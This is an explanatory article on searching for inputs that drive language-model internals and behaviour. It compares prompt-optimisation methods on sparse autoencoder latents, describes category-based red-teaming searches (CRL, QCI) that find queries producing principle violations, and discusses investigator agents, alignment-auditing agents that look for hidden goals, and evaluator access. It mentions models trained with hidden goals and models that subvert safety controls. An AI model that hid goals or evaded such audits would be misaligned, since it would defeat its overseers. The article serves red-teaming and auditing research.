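The main test used 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It measured each evolved prompt's activation relative to the top dataset example, and where the prompt would rank among the top 15. The comparison included BEAST, a beam search that other researchers designed to attack chat models. The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

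| Method | Uses gradients | Beat GCG | Beat BEAST | Beat EPO | Beat ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | yes | – | 56.4% | 63.2% | 29.6% |
| BEAST | no | 43.6% | – | 50.2% | 12.8% |
| EPO | yes | 36.8% | 49.8% | – | 21.4% |
| ADAPT | yes | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% | – |

This seems to contradict ContextBench, where EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents, but the difference probably comes from the test rules. ContextBench excluded unnatural text and ran GCG on only one prompt at a time, while Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency in the scores and gave GCG six independent prompts. They also ran EPO for 50 rounds instead of the original 300. ADAPT's lead is therefore convincing for short searches that aim only at high activation, but less so for other uses.

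They found little benefit from fluency itself. Adding a penalty for disfluent text to GCG lowered the activations, and larger penalties lowered them more. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). GCG's prompts scored about the same with and without the penalty, and ADAPT's scored higher than either. Prompts that produced stronger activations also tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645 for GCG.

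From this, Cardoso and colleagues conclude that high activation recovers meaningful patterns and doesn't just exploit artefacts. But the raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top examples beside the prompts. People can often see why a classifier labelled a fooling image as it did once they know the label, and the raters may likewise have seen patterns in the prompts because they knew what to look for. The scale also gave lower marks to prompts whose pattern differed from the examples, so a prompt that revealed a hidden feature could have scored poorly.

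ADAPT can also target two latents at once, so it can find combinations that a dataset may not contain. For example, one latent responds to Marvel films and another to magnets, and a prompt evolved to activate both included "Stark magnet", a reference to the Marvel character Tony Stark.

Each search took about 80 seconds on one processor. At that rate, searching once for each latent in a 16,384-latent autoencoder would take about 15 days, whereas a single scan of a dataset collects examples for all the latents at once. The search is more practical for a few units of particular interest.

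### What would work without gradients

Most of EPO needs no gradients. Someone who can read only a unit's activation could keep a population, choose the best prompt for each value of λ and restart when progress stops. The fluency score can come from another language model. EPO requires that model to split text into the same tokens as the target, but only so that gradients can pass through both. Without gradients, any open model would work.

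Without gradients, the search would lose its shortlist of promising tokens, but there are several replacements. *FLRT* (2024), a later method for attacking chat models, inserts and deletes tokens at random positions and uses a language model to suggest new ones. The rewriting steps in EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting don't need gradients either, although EPO-Inpainting requires a separate activation for each token.

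The shortlist may also be less useful than it seems. Cardoso and colleagues collected token swaps that raised a latent's activation and checked how high they were ranked by the gradient. Among the swaps that GCG tried, improvements were spread almost evenly over the rankings, although the largest tended to be near the top. Swaps drawn from the model's predictions included many improvements that the gradient ranked low, and the lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change to the prompt, so it can misjudge a change as large as replacing a whole token.

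BEAST comes closest to a fully gradient-free test on internal features, since it uses only forward passes. It tied with EPO on the 486 latents and did slightly better than GCG in the last layers. However, it extends prompts instead of mutating them. It also draws its candidate tokens from the target model's next-token probabilities, which an outsider may not have, though another language model could perhaps supply them.

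Other methods that only read activations try to explain a unit rather than find its strongest input. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) starts from dataset examples that activate a neuron, removes the tokens that don't matter, replaces the important ones with likely substitutes and measures the neuron's activation again. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) treats any part of a model that returns a number as a black box and tests proposed explanations on phrases that a language model writes.

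*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model proposes explanations of a latent, writes test sentences, reads the activations and revises the explanations. The published description of one latent in Qwen3-4b was English contractions ending in "n't", but sentences with "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it, and the loop narrowed the explanation to "can't". In layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, the share of newly written texts that activated the latent as predicted was 0.80 with SAGE's explanations and 0.30 with the published descriptions, though Han and colleagues tested only ten latents per layer. The loop starts from the dataset examples that activate the latent most strongly, so it may miss a feature absent from them.

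AI agents can also search in the opposite direction, from a concept to a latent. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find the best of 131,072 latents in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write texts and read activations and rankings, but could not see the weights. The best agent's latents separated texts about the concept from other texts almost as well as latents chosen by experts, scoring 92.9 compared with 98.9. Amplifying the agents' latents was much less effective at making the model write about the concept. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

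No published study appears to have run a fully gradient-free evolutionary search, like XDream, for the text that most activates an internal feature of a language model. The components exist, but combining them may not work. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the scores of its earlier prompts and asked it to write better ones, without gradients, it named the hidden animal in none of 20 trials. On average, its prompts fitted the data worse than no prompt. Activating a latent differs from that task because part of a pattern may already raise the score. An outsider would also need the latent's value before small activations are set to zero. ContextBench reports some negative activations, so its searches probably had access to this more informative value.

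## Searching when only a language model's answers can be seen

Someone who cannot read a model's latents can still read its answers and have a second model grade them. The unit is then the whole process from prompt to grade, and its activation is the grade. A search can maximise the average grade much as XDream maximises a firing rate, but the grader's mistakes also affect the result.

The highest-scoring prompts tend to be finely tuned strings that no ordinary user would type. Fixed lists of test questions are too short to catch failures that appear once in many thousands of conversations. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Their method, developed in a research programme run by Anthropic, searches for a category of queries that often produces bad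 answers. One category is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

### Scoring a category

The researchers collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets, mostly of conversations with chatbots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query in ten sentences about features such as its content, tone and format. The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on this material. One copy, the category generator, writes categories like those in the data. The other, the query generator, writes queries that fit a given category.

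The grader is a reward model, trained separately for each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." GPT-4.1-Mini compared pairs of queries with their answers and chose the worse violation, and the reward model learned to give each query and answer a score r so that

P(a is worse than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

A gap of 2 means that GPT-4.1-Mini should choose the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. A category's score is the average over 16 queries written for it:

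R(c) = (1/16) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a query and yᵢ is the tested model's answer. An optional filter gives the lowest possible score to any query that openly asks for bad behaviour.

### The two search algorithms

Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL) trains the category generator itself.

1. The generator writes categories in pairs.
2. The query generator writes queries for each category, the tested model answers them, and the reward model scores the answers.
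3. Training makes the generator more likely to write the better category in each pair and less likely to write the other, in proportion to the gap between their scores.
4. The updated generator writes the next pairs.

CRL uses only the gradients of the searchers' own generator, so it works on a closed model. The query generator stays fixed during the search, which helps keep the queries varied and realistic.

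Query-category iteration (QCI) trains nothing during the search.

1. Write one query for each of 240 random categories, score the answers and keep the five highest-scoring queries.
2. Ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet for five attributes that these queries share. Together they form a new category.
3. Make 240 more categories. Forty are random, and the rest use random subsets of the five attributes, with 40 subsets of each size from one to five.
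4. Write and score one query for each category, add them to the pool and again keep the best five.
5. Return to the second step.

QCI is very close to an evolutionary search in which a language model combines the parents. Each search quickly settles on something in its first batch, so a run consists of 15 separate searches.

### Results on seven models

Rahn and colleagues gave each algorithm 102,400 queries to the tested model and compared it with random sampling, which draws categories from a generator that hasn't been trained for the task and keeps the best. The table shows the best category's score for GPT-4.1-Mini, a closed model, averaged over three runs. Scores can be compared only within a row.

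| Principle | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No abuse of the user | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both algorithms also beat random sampling on all 12 principles for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on these four for a Gemma model and a Qwen model. On Llama, CRL found the higher-scoring category for 11 of the 12 principles, but QCI made faster progress with few queries.

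These comparisons used no filter, and many of the winning categories were requests for bad behaviour. For example, the best ones for abuse were instructions to the model to be rude. The table is good evidence that the searches raise the score, but weaker evidence that they find failures in innocent conversations. To find such failures, the researchers turned on the filter and reported selected examples, including some from three Claude models.

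One example concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku and the principle against racism. The queries ask, in Russian, for a specific number of disadvantages of Paris for tourists. A separate judge model found that about 29% of the answers presented migrants as a problem. The researchers replaced one attribute at a time, for instance Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome. All 20 replacements lowered the rate, so the failure depends on the combination of attributes as well as the topic.

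Whether an answer counts as a violation can depend on the grader, as another example shows. When users asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote about its childhood and its parents. The grader counted this as breaking a principle against implying that the assistant has a life history, but a reader might consider it ordinary fiction, since casual essays about family holidays often have a first-person narrator.

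The score also doesn't reflect how common a category is. Suppose one query in 100,000 fits the Paris category. A billion queries would then include 10,000 that fit and produce about 2,900 of these answers. If adding an attribute raised the rate to 50% but only a tenth of those 10,000 queries had it, the narrower category would score higher but account for only 500 answers. CRL tends to add attributes, sometimes ten or more, so its highest-scoring category may account for fewer of these answers in practice than a lower-scoring one.

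### Categories compared with latent vectors

A category does much the same job as a latent vector does for an image generator. It reduces an enormous number of possible inputs to a few choices, and the query generator turns those choices into something realistic. In symbols, the search aims at

c* = argmax E[r(x, y)]

where the average is over queries x written for category c and answers y from the tested model. An image search averages over repeated presentations of one picture, while this search averages over many different queries.

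Averaging over queries gives partial credit to categories that only sometimes produce the behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 2% of answers for a broad category, a sample of 16 queries has a 28% chance of including at least one case. For a narrower category with a rate of 10%, the chance is 81%. The search can detect this improvement long before it finds a category that produces the behaviour reliably. The reward model also gives intermediate scores to answers that only lean towards a violation, which helps further.

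The comparison fails because categories have no smooth geometry. CMA-ES averages successful vectors, but no point lies halfway between "in Russian" and "about Paris", so QCI needs a language model to work out what successful queries have in common.

Words also limit the search more than vectors do, because a category can only specify what someone can describe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was instructed to avoid very specific words from the query, which keeps the categories general but makes a planted password such as "blooming flower" very hard to find.

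In return, a category needs no interpretation, because it is already a hypothesis in words. With evolved pictures, a person has to guess what the effective ones have in common. Scoring a category on newly written queries tests whether it predicts the model's behaviour.

### Investigator models

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train a model, the investigator, to write the prompts directly. Given a target behaviour y, it looks for prompts x that are likely to have caused it. By Bayes' rule, these are the prompts with a high value of p(x) × p(y | x), the product that Nguyen, Clune and colleagues used for images. The investigator first learns to infer a prompt from its answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for prompts that make the tested model more likely to show the behaviour. The paper also describes a step that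 makes the prompts more varied. Most of the searching happens during training, so the investigator can afterwards suggest prompts for a behaviour without starting again.

Rare behaviours give this training almost nothing to learn from, because nearly every attempt earns zero. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, describes a remedy called the propensity bound. A second model, the proposal model, writes answers that show the behaviour, and the method uses them to calculate a minimum for how prone the tested model is to it. The simplest bound of this kind is

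log P(behaviour | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) − log q(y)]

where q is the proposal model, which here writes only answers that show the behaviour, and p(y | x) is the tested model's probability of giving the same answer. Suppose q always writes one particular answer, which the tested model would give once in a million tries after one prompt and once in 100,000 after another. A thousand sampled answers would almost certainly include no example for either prompt, but the bound is ten times higher for the second. The investigator gets partial credit where the answers alone would give none.

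Calculating this bound requires the tested model's probability for text it didn't write, whereas CRL and QCI need only the model's answers. Closed chat models rarely provide such probabilities. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes tests on open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen.

Rahn and colleagues object that behaviour found by optimising single prompts can depend on the exact wording, so it may never appear in real use. Transluce has begun to address this by varying one feature of a scenario at a time and measuring the effect.

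### From behaviour to internal features

Any of these searches can show that a model produces a certain kind of answer, estimate how often it does so for a defined set of queries, and identify which attributes change that rate. They cannot show which internal feature is responsible, because different internal arrangements can produce identical answers.

Suppose one model has a unit a that responds to Russian and a unit b that responds to complaints about Paris, and its answer depends only on a + b. A second model has one unit that returns a + b and another that returns a − b. If the second model computes its answer from a + b in the same way and ignores a − b, the two models give the same answer to every prompt. No number of queries could tell them apart, although reading their activations would show that their units differ.

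More generally, if g(x) is the vector inside the model and h turns it into an answer, then for any invertible matrix A,

h(g(x)) = h(A⁻¹(A g(x)))

The vectors g(x) and A g(x) contain the same information in different units. Answers cannot show which version a model uses.

A behaviour may also have no single feature behind it. Rahn and colleagues suspect that training on separate datasets leaves accidental associations, for example between a language, a list format and a kind of content. This explanation would fit the Paris result, but they did not test it. Conversely, a unit that detects whether the model is being tested could be highly active without changing the answer, and a search through answers would have no signal to follow.

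Someone with access to the model's internals could start with the Paris category and record sparse autoencoder latents on its queries and on the 20 altered versions. They could then look for latents whose activity follows the rate of bad answers, and suppress each one to see whether the rate falls. Suppression is the important step because a latent that merely detects Russian would also be more active on the original queries than on the Polish ones.

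Investigators can also start with a model's internals and then test their ideas against its answers. In one example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Even with such tools, the paper reports, the agent found the hidden goal of a specially trained model in only 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on an early idea.

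### Who has more than the answers in late 2026

Most outsiders testing a leading closed model still work only from its answers, but a few organisations now see much more. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). A chain of thought gives a search more text to score, but it is still output and may leave out what caused the answer.

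In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety and wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

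METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on those points.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms for two of these organizations are narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR.

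- Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and transcripts of earlier runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this is not comparable to an employee's access, and that Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. The terms do not mention activations or weights.
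- Apollo Research gets four months for a team of six, who will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

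### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than a model's answers. They said that testing answers alone makes it hard to understand how a system will behave on new inputs, to study its parts separately or to work out how to fix a fault, and that such tests can be falsely reassuring. They wanted auditors to have white-box access and information about how the developer built and deployed the model.

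If 102,400 random queries produced no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 34,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or about 29,000 violations in a billion queries. A search with CRL or QCI that finds no violation doesn't provide even that limit, because neither method samples queries at their natural frequency.

One reply is that answers are what users see. A harmful answer to an innocent query is a real fault whatever caused it, and Rahn and colleagues found such faults in closed models without reading any activations. This justifies using black-box tests to find faults, but a test that finds none doesn't prove that the model is safe.

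Internal evidence can also mislead, as the feather unit that produced a doughnut shows. More access gives auditors more ways to check a hypothesis, but they still have to do the checks.

Developers also worry about leaks of trade secrets and weights. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards, including secure sites where auditors could work. The 2026 arrangements resemble that proposal. An evolutionary search on an internal unit would need only the unit's activations, so the developer would not have to share the weights.

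Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that access to the finished model, however deep, comes too late for some risks. A model may cause harm inside the company developing it long before release, and the danger may depend on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it is used. No search over inputs can check that coverage, whether the search reads answers or activations.
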